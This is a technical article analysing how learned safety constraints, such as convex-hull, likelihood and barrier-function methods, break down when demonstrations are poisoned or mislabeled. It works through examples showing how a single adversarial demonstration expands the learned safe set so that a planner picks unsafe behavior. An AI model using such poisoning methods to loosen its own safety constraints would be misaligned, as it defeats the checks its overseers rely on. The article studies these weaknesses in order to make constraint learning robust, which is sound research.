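# How Robust Learned Safety Constraints Are to Poisoned or Mislabeled Demonstrations

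## Learning constraints from demonstrations, and how demonstrations go wrong

In constraint learning, a machine learning algorithm, called the learner, estimates what a system must not do from recordings of acceptable behavior, called demonstrations. For a car or a robot, a demonstration is a trajectory, the sequence of situations the machine was in and the actions it took. For a language model, it is a prompt and its answer. Nearly every method assumes that the demonstrations are safe. Real collections contain errors, however, and some may contain entries planted by an attacker, so it matters how many bad demonstrations it takes for a learner to start permitting behavior it should forbid.

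### Why learn a constraint at all

Some safety rules are easier to learn from demonstrations than to write down, such as how large a gap a driver should leave when merging onto a highway. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small gap is enough in slow, dense traffic and decent weather, while fast driving on an emptier road in bad weather requires a much larger one. Few engineers could write a formula for this, but recordings of people doing it competently are easy to get. The recordings don't have to show the same task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use trajectories of drivers turning left and right to infer rules that a car going straight must also obey.

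One could instead learn a penalty for bad behavior and add it to the system's other goals. Liu and colleagues give an example of why this is weaker than learning a constraint. In it, the shortest route earns 10 points but passes through a dangerous spot, a detour earns 9, and the experts always take the detour. A penalty of 1.5 for the dangerous spot explains their choice, since it lowers the shortest route's score to 8.5. But in a place where the detour earns only 8, a system with the same penalty drives through the dangerous spot, whereas a constraint would still rule it out.

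Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the family of methods that the survey covers, infers such constraints largely from what experts don't do. If a shortcut would increase reward but no expert ever takes it, the learner concludes that the shortcut is forbidden. A single demonstration of someone taking it undermines that inference. The standard assumption is still that the demonstrations are clean. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) drops several older requirements, such as known dynamics and examples of violations, but it still assumes that every expert trajectory obeys the constraints.

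### Safe sets and their two errors

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions cⱼ, each with a threshold ξⱼ. A policy is safe if its expected discounted cost stays within every threshold:

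Jⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξⱼ for every j.

The safe set consists of all the behaviors that pass these tests. To represent it geometrically, Lindner and colleagues describe each step by d features, numbers between 0 and 1 such as how far the car intrudes on the gap ahead. A policy's feature expectation, f(π), is the expected discounted sum of those numbers over a whole run, so every policy becomes a point in d-dimensional space. If γ is 0.9, a driver who intrudes fully at every step scores 1/(1−γ) = 10 on that feature, and a driver who never does scores 0. Every policy therefore lies inside a box with sides of length 1/(1−γ). If each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights φⱼ, then Jⱼ(π) equals φⱼ·f(π), and each constraint cuts the box along a flat boundary. The safe set is the part of the box on the permitted side of every boundary.

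A hard constraint sets the threshold ξⱼ at the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, so no trajectory may exceed it. A soft constraint sets ξⱼ higher and applies it to the average cost. For example, a policy with zero cost on nineteen of twenty trajectories and a cost of 5 on the other has an average cost of 0.25, which satisfies a soft threshold of 0.5. Someone inspecting the data can therefore judge a single trajectory unsafe under a hard constraint, but under a soft one, the trajectory with a cost of 5 may be a legitimate sample from a safe policy.

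The learned safe set is an estimate of the true one, and it can err by expansion, admitting unsafe behavior, or by contraction, excluding safe behavior. An expanded set lets the car tailgate in the rain, while a contracted one keeps it waiting on the ramp when it could safely merge. Both errors occur even with flawless data because many different constraints explain the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues stress. Learners that pick the smallest set of prohibitions consistent with the data tend toward expansion, while those that forbid everything they have not seen, such as the convex-hull methods covered in the next section, tend toward contraction.

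### Four ways a demonstration can be faulty

People often lump all imperfect demonstrations together as "noisy", which hides differences that matter for safety.

With noisy measurement, the driver behaved safely but the sensors recorded it slightly wrong. Every point shifts a little in feature space, so a safe point near the boundary may land just outside it. Liu and colleagues note that soft constraints can allow for this noise.

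Demonstrations can also be inefficient without violating any constraint. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) concerns competent people whose control interface limits them to an inefficient path to the goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that their safety guarantee still holds for safe but suboptimal demonstrations. They need near-optimal ones only to show that the learned safe set eventually becomes large enough. Methods that rely on optimality are more vulnerable because a pointless detour looks like the avoidance of something forbidden, which probably shrinks the learned safe set.

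A mislabeled demonstration is an unsafe one that somebody recorded as safe, or the reverse, by accident: a near miss that nobody flagged, for instance. A poisoned demonstration is one that an adversary chose or altered in order to change what the learner learns. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats both as contamination, with causes that range from a curator's mistakes to deliberate attack. Two such trajectories may be identical point for point. What differs is where the bad ones fall, since accidents land wherever the recording process happens to fail and an attacker puts them where they do the most damage. (The 2024 method of Xu and Liu, which the survey also covers, is robust in another sense: it deals with noise in the environment's dynamics, not with demonstrations that break the rules.)

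### Who corrupts the data, and what they can see

Proving anything about bad demonstrations requires a contamination model, a precise statement of what the corrupting process may do. Let P be the distribution of clean demonstrations, n the number of demonstrations the learner receives, and η the contamination rate, the fraction of the data that is corrupt.

| Model | What happens to the data | What the adversary knows |
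|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance flips each label with probability η and leaves the behavior alone | No adversary |
| Huber contamination | Each demonstration comes from the mixture (1−η)P + ηQ, where the adversary picks Q | Possibly P and the algorithm, but never the actual sample |
| Malicious errors | A coin with probability η of heads strikes positions at random, and the adversary fills them | The demonstrations so far, but none of the later ones |
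| Adversarial replacement | The adversary picks an η-fraction of the sample and overwrites it | The whole clean sample |

Statisticians call adversarial replacement "strong contamination", and learning theorists call it "nasty noise" (Blanc and Valiant, 2024, *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*).

In a dataset of 1,000 recorded merges with η = 1%, Huber contamination means that about ten merges come from a source the attacker designed without seeing the other 990. Under malicious errors, the attacker controls about ten randomly selected slots and can fill them with tailgating, but cannot choose which honest recordings are lost. The replacing adversary can inspect all 1,000 merges, remove the ten that best show how drivers behave in heavy rain, and replace them with dangerous ones.

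Each corruption model includes the weaker ones as special cases. Random label noise is a Huber mixture in which Q is the clean distribution with its labels reversed. A malicious adversary can imitate any Huber mixture by filling each slot it controls with a fresh draw from Q. The replacing adversary can imitate the malicious one by choosing slots at random, provided the number of replacements can vary as it would if coin tosses selected the slots. Adversarial replacement is therefore the strongest model, and a guarantee against it also holds for the others. The guarantee also holds against attackers who can only add or only delete examples, as *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes. If a learner accepts only what its demonstrations cover, planting unsafe examples expands the set it accepts, and deleting safe ones contracts it.

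Random label noise needs some translation, because a collection of demonstrations that are all marked safe has no visible labels to flip. Suppose an annotator reviews a stream of driving of which a share u is unsafe, errs with probability η in either direction, and keeps only what gets the label "safe". The unsafe share of the resulting collection is

uη / (uη + (1−u)(1−η)).

With u at 10% and η at 5%, about 0.6% of the collection is unsafe. Raising u to 50% increases that to 5%, so an annotator's error rate is a poor estimate of the contamination rate in the learner's data. Honest mistakes can also be systematic. For example, a distance sensor that fails in rain will mislabel only rainy merges, a pattern that fits a Huber mixture but not random label noise.

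The appropriate adversary model depends on the attacker's access to the data. A stranger who uploads trajectories to an open dataset can only add data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) lets such an adversary add nη/(1−η) points to n clean ones, so adding ten uploads to 990 honest recordings corresponds to η = 1%. Someone with write access to the database can replace existing recordings and is therefore a replacing adversary.

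Seeing the data before corrupting it gives an adversary only limited extra power, at least in principle. Blanc and Valiant compare an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample first, with an oblivious one, who can make the same kinds of change but must commit to them beforehand. To defend against the adaptive adversary, they take an algorithm that withstands the oblivious one on n examples, collect a much larger sample, and run the algorithm on n examples picked from it at random. The two situations then become almost indistinguishable. They conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. However, the size of the larger sample in their main theorem grows as the fourth power of n. For 1,000 demonstrations that is a trillion, before constants, which is too many to record. A better proof may reduce this number, but some increase is unavoidable. In one estimation task they describe,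 defending against an adversary who deletes examples adaptively requires roughly the square of the sample size that suffices against an oblivious one.

Malicious and nasty noise differ in what the adversary sees, and also in that only the nasty adversary can choose which good examples to destroy. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, ask how much harder this makes learning when the learner must run in a reasonable (polynomial) time. With unlimited computing time, the two are equally manageable up to constants, because exhaustive search for the best-fitting rule reduces the error to the order of η under either. The rules they study sort inputs into two classes and are learned from labeled examples. The accuracy tolerance α is the error allowed in the learned rule, and the failure probability δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it.

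Malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent for a learner that must work on any input distribution. An efficient learner that reaches error α under malicious noise at rate η can be turned into an efficient one that reaches error of about α(1−η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. If α is 2% and η is 1%, the second error is about 3%. This works because deleting examples amounts to changing the input distribution, and the learner can already handle any distribution.

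The equivalence no longer holds if the distribution is fixed in advance. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography rests), the malicious noise rate that efficient learners can tolerate may exceed the tolerable nasty rate by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof hides a secret key in the labels. A malicious adversary can only contradict an honest example, which shows the learner that this bit of the key is unreliable, while a nasty adversary can overwrite the bit undetected. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of about two.

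Constraint learners are closer to the favorable case, since nobody knows the exact distribution of human driving. But the theorem covers learning from both examples labeled safe and examples labeled unsafe. Many constraint learners have only examples labeled safe, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

### How much contamination ruins an estimate

The finite-sample breakdown point measures an estimator's worst-case robustness. Donoho and Huber defined it in 1983 as the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to push an estimate beyond any bound. If the adversary replaces m of n points, the fraction is m/n. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, use the other common version, in which the adversary adds m points to the original n and the fraction is m/(n+m). The calculations below use replacement.

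Suppose nine drivers pass a camera at 81, 84, 86, 88, 90, 91, 93, 95 and 97 km/h. The mean is about 89.4, the median 90 and the maximum 97. If a misplaced decimal point turns the last entry into 970, the mean jumps to about 186 and the maximum to 970, while the median stays at 90. A single large enough error can move the mean and the maximum arbitrarily far, so both have a breakdown point of 1/n, here 1/9. If an adversary replaces the four slowest entries with enormous ones, the median rises only to 97, a speed one of the drivers actually drove. A fifth replacement can make it arbitrarily large. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives the general formula for the median's breakdown point as ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down.

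The trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median. It discards the k smallest and the k largest values and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, note that k = 0 gives the ordinary mean and the largest possible k gives a median. An adversary needs k+1 extreme values to keep one from being trimmed, so the breakdown point is (k+1)/n.

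Corrupted data can still shift an estimate that has a high breakdown point. For normally distributed data and η below one third, Kamath gives the median's error as on the order of 1/√n + η. More data shrinks only the first term.

The definition must change before it applies to safe sets, because feature expectations are bounded and cannot go to infinity. Suppose the camera cannot record speeds above 200 km/h. With 1,000 recordings, one false entry can move the mean by at most 0.2 km/h, but it can raise the maximum to 200 km/h. The old definition gave the mean and the maximum the same score. With bounded data, neither would ever break down under that definition, so it would be useless for judging a speed limit learned from the maximum.

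*Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) suggests that, where the possible values are bounded, breakdown may mean that the estimate reaches the boundary. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* gives more helpful advice for this case, which is to keep to the spirit of the idea and look for the smallest contamination that makes an estimate uninformative or unusable. The natural reading of "unusable" for a safe set is that it admits a behavior of the attacker's choosing. Fix an unsafe behavior z, and let m(z) be the smallest number of the n demonstrations that the adversary must replace for the learned safe set to contain z. The breakdown point for expansion is the largest value of m(z)/n over all unsafe z, since with that fraction the adversary can get any unsafe behavior accepted. The breakdown point for contraction is defined in the same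 way, except that z is safe and the adversary wants it excluded. Estimates of spread can also fail in two ways, by "exploding" to infinity or "imploding" to zero, as *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) recounts.

Suppose the true limit in the nine-driver example is 100 km/h and the learner permits any speed up to the fastest one demonstrated. An adversary can make it accept 150 by replacing one recording with a car doing 150, so the breakdown point for expansion is 1/9. To make it reject 85, which is safe, the adversary must replace all seven recordings at or above 85. If the learner instead permits speeds only up to the median, the adversary needs five replacements to make it accept 150 but only three to make it reject 85. Even without tampering, this learner rejects 91 through 97, which are also safe.

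A constraint learner can therefore easily resist expansion of the permitted set if shrinking that set carries no penalty. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes a similar degenerate case in ordinary estimation, where an estimator that ignores the data and returns a constant has a breakdown point of 1. The corresponding constraint learner forbids everything, whether or not the demonstrations are poisoned.

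### What counts as one demonstration

A contamination rate can change enormously with the unit counted. Suppose 50 drivers supply 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps each, for a total of 200,000 state-action pairs. One unsafe action in one trajectory corrupts 0.0005% of the pairs and 0.1% of the trajectories. One unsafe action in every trajectory corrupts 0.5% of the pairs but 100% of the trajectories. If one reckless driver contributed 300 of the trajectories, 2% of the drivers account for 30% of the trajectories. In the last two cases, whether a guarantee that holds up to η = 5% applies depends on which unit η counts.

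The right unit for counting corrupted data depends partly on how the learner combines its data. Many of the likelihood methods in Liu and colleagues' survey sum terms over state-action pairs, so a long trajectory weighs more than a short one. Lindner and colleagues average the features of several trajectories from the same policy and treat the average as one demonstration. With twenty trajectories per policy, a single bad one can move that average by at most a twentieth of the feature's range, while a driver who is reckless on all twenty can move it by up to the full range.

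The effect of bad demonstrations also depends on where the errors come from. Trajectories from a public road come from drivers with different skills, vehicles and attitudes to risk, yet Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, report that existing methods typically assume a single expert or several with identical objectives. When errors come from particular drivers, they are clustered, so the malicious and Huber models, which corrupt each trajectory independently, misdescribe the data. If one reckless driver out of 50 supplies 300 of the 1,000 trajectories, the adversarial replacement model still applies, but only at η = 30%. Counting by driver lowers η to 2% and makes independent errors plausible again, but it reduces the sample size from 1,000 to 50.

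## Learners that trust every demonstration

Many constraint learners require the learned safe set to fit every demonstration. This rule gives strong guarantees with short proofs when all the demonstrations are safe, but it also makes the learner accept an unsafe demonstration, no matter how many others are evidence against it.

### The convex hull of the demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues built Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) to learn from drivers whose individual goals are unknown. As before, the feature expectation f(π) represents each policy as a point, and each constraint φⱼ·f(π) ≤ ξⱼ sets a flat boundary. If two points lie on the permitted side of a flat boundary, so does the line segment between them. Any mixture of two safe policies, such as tossing a coin before each trip to decide which to follow, is therefore also safe.

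From k demonstrated policies π₁, …, πₖ, CoCoRL forms the set of all policies whose feature expectation is a weighted average of theirs:

f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1.

This set is the convex hull of the demonstrations. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The safety theorem states that every policy in the hull is safe, and the proof takes one line per constraint:

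φⱼ·f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ φⱼ·f(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The inequality replaces each demonstration's cost with the threshold, which is valid only if every demonstration with a positive weight has a cost within the threshold. The theorem's only other assumption is that costs are linear in known features. The learner doesn't have to know the drivers' rewards or the number of constraints.

CoCoRL then rewrites the hull as a list of linear inequalities, and a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm searches inside it for the best policy for the new task's reward. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that fit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy.

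They list their assumption that demonstrations are safe as a main limitation and leave learning from potentially unsafe ones to future work. Their experiments don't test this assumption either, because the demonstrations come from policies optimized under the true constraints.

The hull is one case of the closure algorithm, an older rule in learning theory that outputs the smallest set in a preselected class that contains every positive example. For the hull, that class is the convex sets. The class must be closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two sets in the class is also in the class, or there may be no single smallest set. If the true safe set belongs to the class and the examples are all safe, the true set contains every example, so the smallest such set must lie inside it. The closure algorithm therefore never expands the safe set on clean data, and its only error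 is contraction, which further examples can reduce. The rule that permits any speed up to the fastest one demonstrated is the closure algorithm for ranges of speed starting at zero.

The first step of this argument fails if even one example is unsafe. The true safe set then doesn't contain all the examples, so the smallest set is no longer guaranteed to lie inside it.

### One bad demonstration in a triangle

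Let x measure how close a car gets to the one ahead and y how fast it goes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A driver may be close or fast but not both, so the true safe set is the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1. A learner receives 100 safe demonstrations, 10 at each corner of the triangle and 70 inside. Their convex hull is the triangle, which has an area of 0.5.

Now an adversary replaces one of the 70 demonstrations with a reckless drive at (1, 1), as close and as fast as possible. The hull becomes the whole unit square, and its area doubles to 1. This one drive affects the hull as much as the ten honest drives at each of the other corners, because a hull doesn't depend on how many demonstrations are at each corner.

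The adversary can make the hull include any other unsafe behavior z in the same way, by replacing one demonstration with z. In the notation of the previous section, m(z) = 1 for every unsafe z outside the original hull, so the breakdown point for expansion is 1/n, or 1% here. This is the lowest possible breakdown point for any learner that starts out with a correct safe set.

The damage increases with the number of features. With d features whose sum may not exceed 1, the safe set is a d-dimensional version of the triangle. A single demonstration with every feature at 1 has a sum of d times the limit, and it makes the learned set's volume d times that of the safe set. With ten features, one bad drive makes the learned set ten times as large as it should be.

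CoCoRL's practical version makes it nearly certain that such a point gets in. Many demonstrations lie close together, and a hull built from all of them can have so many redundant corners that it causes numerical problems. The algorithm therefore starts from one random demonstration and repeatedly adds whichever remaining one is farthest from the current hull. It stops when the farthest is closer than a chosen distance, or when it has added a set number of points. In the triangle example, if it starts from a demonstration at (0, 0) or in the middle of the triangle, the second point it adds is (1, 1). From any other start, (1, 1) is still among the first five. Once the three honest corners are in, (1, 1) lies about 0.71 from the hull, so only a stopping distance larger than that would keep it out. The procedure discards points that add little to the hull, and an outlier is the opposite of that.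 (Methods that deliberately trim the hull's outermost points come later.)

Collecting more data also makes a bad demonstration more likely. In the earlier example, about 0.6% of the annotator's collection ends up unsafe. Lindner and colleagues needed around 200 demonstrations for good performance in their driving simulator. A collection of that size from this annotator would contain at least one unsafe demonstration about 69% of the time, and a collection of 1,000 would contain one more than 99% of the time. Most of these unsafe demonstrations would be less extreme than (1, 1), but the hull would still stretch to include each of them.

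CoCoRL can't detect the bad demonstration at (1, 1) from the fact that no honest driver went there, because it has no information about what the drivers wanted. The driver at (1, 0) may dislike speed, and the one at (0, 1) may dislike being close to other cars. Lindner and colleagues describe a way to identify policies that must be unsafe if every demonstrator was optimal, but it doesn't rule out (1, 1) when applied to the honest demonstrations in this example.

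### What a planner does with a small expansion

Learning theory usually measures error as the share of cases that a learned rule gets wrong, but a safe set with a small error by this measure can still lead a planner to act unsafely every time. Suppose the bad demonstration is at (0.55, 0.55) instead of (1, 1). The hull's area increases from 0.5 to 0.55, and a point drawn at random from it is unsafe about 9% of the time. A planner instead picks the point with the highest reward. If the reward is x + y, the corners from correct demonstrations score at most 1 and the bad demonstration scores 1.1, so the planner always chooses the bad one. With the original outlier, it chooses (1, 1) and incurs twice the permitted cost.

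This happens because a linear reward over a convex hull always has a maximum at a corner, and every corner of this hull is a demonstration. Lindner and colleagues compare CoCoRL with an idealized imitator that stores the demonstrated policies and, for each new reward, picks the one that scores highest. The two return the same policies when the rewards and constraints are linear and neither the task nor the environment changes.

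How often the search ends at a bad demonstration depends on the tasks. For a reward of ax + by, the planner chooses (1, 1) whenever a and b are both positive, which covers a quarter of all possible reward directions. It chooses the milder outlier at (0.55, 0.55) in only about 3% of directions. But real tasks aren't spread evenly over directions. A constraint on closeness and speed is useful because many drivers would gain from more of both, and tasks that reward both are the ones that lead to the outlier.

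### Grids, boxes and contradictions

A learner that is given the demonstrators' objective can infer constraints from the routes they avoided. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, divide the space of possible situations into cells and give each a variable that is 0 if the cell is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. The variables of the cells that a demonstration visits must sum to 0. The method then samples routes that satisfy every known constraint and meet the objective better than the demonstration does. An optimal demonstrator would have taken such a route if it were allowed, so each one must contain an unsafe cell, and its variables must sum to at least 1. A solver searches for values that satisfy all these conditions.

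In one small example, a 5-by-5 grid has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations cut that to 256, and the sampled routes cut it to 3. With demonstrations alone, each newly visited cell halves the number of remaining candidates. A bad demonstration that crosses a single forbidden cell therefore eliminates every candidate that forbids that cell, including the true one.

A bad demonstration can also cause an error elsewhere. Suppose an honest driver's detour shows that a shorter route through cells A and B contains something unsafe, and that the unsafe cell is A. If a bad demonstration passes through A alone, the program must mark A safe, so it wrongly marks B unsafe to explain the detour. If the bad demonstration passes through both A and B, the solver reports that the problem has no solution, which at least alerts the engineers.

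A contradiction between demonstrations does more harm if nobody checks for it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, describe the unsafe region with a few parameters, such as the edges of boxes, and solve a mathematical program to find values that make every demonstration both permitted and locally optimal. To test whether a state is guaranteed safe, they add the requirement that it be unsafe. If the program then has no solution, they conclude that the state is safe. But if the demonstrations contradict each other, the program has no solution even without the added requirement, so every state passes the test, including those inside obstacles. An engineer can avoid this by first checking that the program has a solution without the added requirement.

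Both methods have versions for imperfect demonstrators, but these versions still assume that every demonstration is safe. The 2020 version turns the optimality conditions into penalties but still requires every demonstration to satisfy the constraints. The 2018 version assigns each sampled route a probability of being unsafe. In a test where people steered a simulated car, this probability was 1 for routes with less than 90% of the demonstrated route's cost, and it fell to zero as the cost approached that of the demonstration. The method still treated the cells that the person drove through as certainly safe.

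How much area a bad demonstration opens up depends on the hypothesis class, the collection of sets from which the learner may choose. On a grid with cells 0.1 wide, a demonstration at (1, 1) opens one cell, with an area of 0.01. The convex learner opens 0.5, fifty times as much, because it must also accept everything between the outlier and the honest demonstrations. A learner that models an obstacle as a single box can lose half the obstacle to one trajectory through the middle, since no box that avoids the path can cover both sides. The assumptions that let a learner generalize from a few good demonstrations also make it generalize from a bad one. A grid learner loses less because it generalizes less, but it also learns little about cells that nobody visits. A planner can still reach the unsafe place under a grid learner, because a bad trajectory opens every cell along its path.

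The newest method in this line, published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, also relies on clean demonstrations. In one version, for constraints of a known form, the learned constraint must allow every recorded step. In one test, a simulated running robot must not move back past position −3, and the method estimates this limit as −2.98 from one expert trajectory. If a second trajectory reached −10, this requirement would force the estimate to −10 or lower, even if a hundred others had turned back at −3.

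Their other version represents the constraint with a neural network and only penalizes it for excluding demonstrated steps, so one bad step no longer determines the learned constraint. Part of its training perturbs the demonstrators' actions slightly, predicts the result using dynamics learned from the demonstrations, and treats any change that would have earned more reward as evidence of a violation. This step still relies on the demonstrators being optimal. If one of them was merely slow, the method may label a harmless improvement unsafe. On five simulated robot tasks, this version reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with a leading earlier method that also received 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behavior. Not needing unsafe data is a practical advantage, but it makes the learner more dependent on clean expert data.

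### A likelihood of zero

Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method infers constraints by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the demonstrations most probable. It is designed for small environments with known rewards. A trajectory's probability is proportional to e raised to its reward if it obeys the constraints, and zero if it doesn't. Forbidding something that nobody did raises the probability of everything that people did do, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. But if even one demonstration violates a constraint, the full set of demonstrations has zero probability under that constraint, so the learner can't choose it.

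In the earlier example, a demonstrator chooses between a shortcut worth 10 points and a detour worth 9. With no constraint, the model predicts that a demonstrator takes the detour about 27% of the time, so the probability that 100 demonstrators all take it is about 10⁻⁵⁷. If the shortcut is forbidden, that probability is 1, so 100 detours are overwhelming evidence for the constraint. But if a 101st demonstrator takes the shortcut, that trajectory has probability zero under the constraint. The likelihood is a product over demonstrations, so the whole dataset also has probability zero. Without the constraint, its probability is still about 10⁻⁵⁷, so the unconstrained explanation now has the higher likelihood.

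Hard constraints thus force a statistical method to fit every demonstration, so its breakdown point is also 1/n. Here too, the damage depends on how general the candidate constraints are. If the candidate is "never drive on the grass", one demonstration of a car with a wheel on the grass eliminates the rule for all grass. Learners with graded likelihoods, which make a violation improbable instead of impossible, don't have this particular weakness.

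### Barrier functions fitted to safe trajectories

A control barrier function is a function h of a system's state that certifies that the system can stay in the region where h ≥ 0. At every state in the region, some available control must keep h from falling too fast as it approaches zero. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) fit such a function to recorded states and controls. They place a small ball around each recorded state and call the union of the balls D. They require h to exceed a positive margin at recorded states well inside D, to be clearly negative at sampled points in a thin layer around D, and to fall no faster than the condition allows under the expert's controls. If the samples are dense enough and h is smooth enough, the certified region lies inside D.

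The safety proof also assumes that D lies inside the true safe set, meaning that every state near a recorded one is safe. A bad trajectory adds unsafe balls to D. It might seem that h could still be negative in those balls, because the positive-margin requirement exempts recorded states too close to the surrounding layer, and a lone trajectory through otherwise empty space is close to that layer along its whole length.

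The condition on the rate of change prevents the fit from excluding any part of a bad trajectory that begins in the certified region. In the simplest version, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −h, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵗ along the recorded path, and if h is nonnegative at the start, it never becomes negative. If a drive starts normally and ends in dangerous tailgating, either the certified region includes the tailgating, or no function satisfies all the requirements and the fit fails. When the fit succeeds, the bad path adds only a narrow strip to the certified region. In one experiment, the balls around the recorded states have a radius of about 0.017, so a bad path of length 1 adds an area of roughly 0.03 at most.

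Barrier methods have one defense that CoCoRL lacks. Engineers can often define the unsafe states themselves, such as two aircraft less than 0.5 units apart in another of these experiments, and need demonstrations only to learn how to avoid them. They can then delete every recorded state that is unsafe by that definition. This doesn't help when the demonstrations are supposed to teach which states are unsafe. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues replace the strict requirements with penalties, which a single bad trajectory can't always override.

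### Small errors everywhere and one large error

Several of these methods have robust versions, but they usually protect against measurement noise of limited size. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) consider a car that estimates its position from camera images and has only an approximate model of its own motion. They assume known bounds on the errors in the position estimate and the model, and tighten the barrier condition to cover the worst case within those bounds. They also assume that every state recorded in the demonstrations was safe.

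Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, similarly assume that all disturbances lie in known, bounded sets and that the demonstrator's policy satisfies the constraints even in the worst case. They prove that if transmission errors corrupt the recordings, the error in the method's reconstruction of the demonstrator's control law grows in proportion to the size of the corruption. This result is much less reassuring if one recording is badly corrupted than if every recording is slightly off.

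One of CoCoRL's two protections is that it averages over trajectories from the same policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough trajectories per policy, violations stay below any chosen tolerance with high probability. Averaging doesn't help if the policy itself is reckless, because more trajectories only give a more precise estimate of (1, 1).

The other protection is the guaranteed hull. Each demonstration becomes a small region, rather than a point, that contains its true feature expectation with high probability. The learner accepts a policy only if it is in the hull for every possible position of the true points within their regions. Suppose each coordinate in the triangle example may be off by 0.05. With the bad demonstration included, the guaranteed hull is the square from 0.05 to 0.95 in each direction. The planner now stops at (0.95, 0.95), where x + y is 1.9 instead of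 2, still well above the limit of 1.

To treat (1, 1) as a noisy recording of a safe drive, the method would have to allow an error of 0.5 in each coordinate, so that the true point could have been (0.5, 0.5). It would have to allow the same error in the honest demonstrations, which would shrink the guaranteed hull to the single point (0.5, 0.5).

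## Likelihood and classifier methods on demonstrations that break the rules

A learner whose constraint is a matter of degree does not have to accept every demonstration. Neural-network versions of inverse constrained reinforcement learning use a feasibility function φ(s, a), which estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely action a is to be safe in state s. (This φ is unrelated to the constraint weights φⱼ in earlier sections.) A bad demonstration raises φ for the state-action pairs it contains, by an amount that depends on the evidence against it.

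### The loop and its likelihood

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) starts with demonstrations and a simulator that rewards the task but lacks the constraint. Its algorithm first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can while staying where φ is high. It then compares the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations, raising φ where the demonstrators went and lowering it where the policy went. If the policy takes a shortcut that no demonstrator takes, φ falls there, and the next round of training steers the policy toward another route. The algorithm repeats both steps until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

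The adjustment of φ follows from a likelihood. Let φ(τ) be the product of φ over all the steps of a trajectory τ. The maximum-entropy model gives τ a probability proportional to e^r(τ) · φ(τ), where r(τ) is its total reward. For n demonstrations τ₁, …, τₙ, the average log-likelihood is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ) ] − log Z, where Z = Σ_τ e^r(τ) · φ(τ).

Differentiating log Z yields an average over the model's own trajectories, so the gradient is

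∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ log φ(τᵢ) − E[ ∇ log φ(τ) ],

with τ in the last term drawn from the current policy. Anwar and colleagues add a small reward for keeping φ close to 1, because otherwise the learner could explain the data by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated.

### Where the pull and the push balance

Take one state-action pair x, and suppose φ(x) can change without affecting φ elsewhere. Let d(x) be the average number of visits to x per demonstration and p(x) the average number per policy trajectory. Then

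∂L/∂φ(x) = d(x)/φ(x) − p(x)/φ(x).

The demonstrations pull φ(x) up, and the policy's samples push it down. A demonstrated visit pulls on φ itself 90 times as hard where φ is 0.01 as where it is 0.9. But φ is usually the output of a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the pull on the sigmoid's input is 1 − φ(x) per visit, which never exceeds 1. That pull is still close to its maximum where the learned constraint forbids x and close to zero where it already allows x, so a demonstration that breaks the rules moves the network much more than another one that follows them.

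The balance point is an inference from this formula, and Anwar and colleagues do not report it. If φ(x) stays between 0 and 1, the two forces cancel when p(x) = d(x), so φ settles at the value that makes the policy visit x as often as the demonstrators do. If 1% of demonstrators take a forbidden shortcut, the policy ends up taking it 1% of the time.

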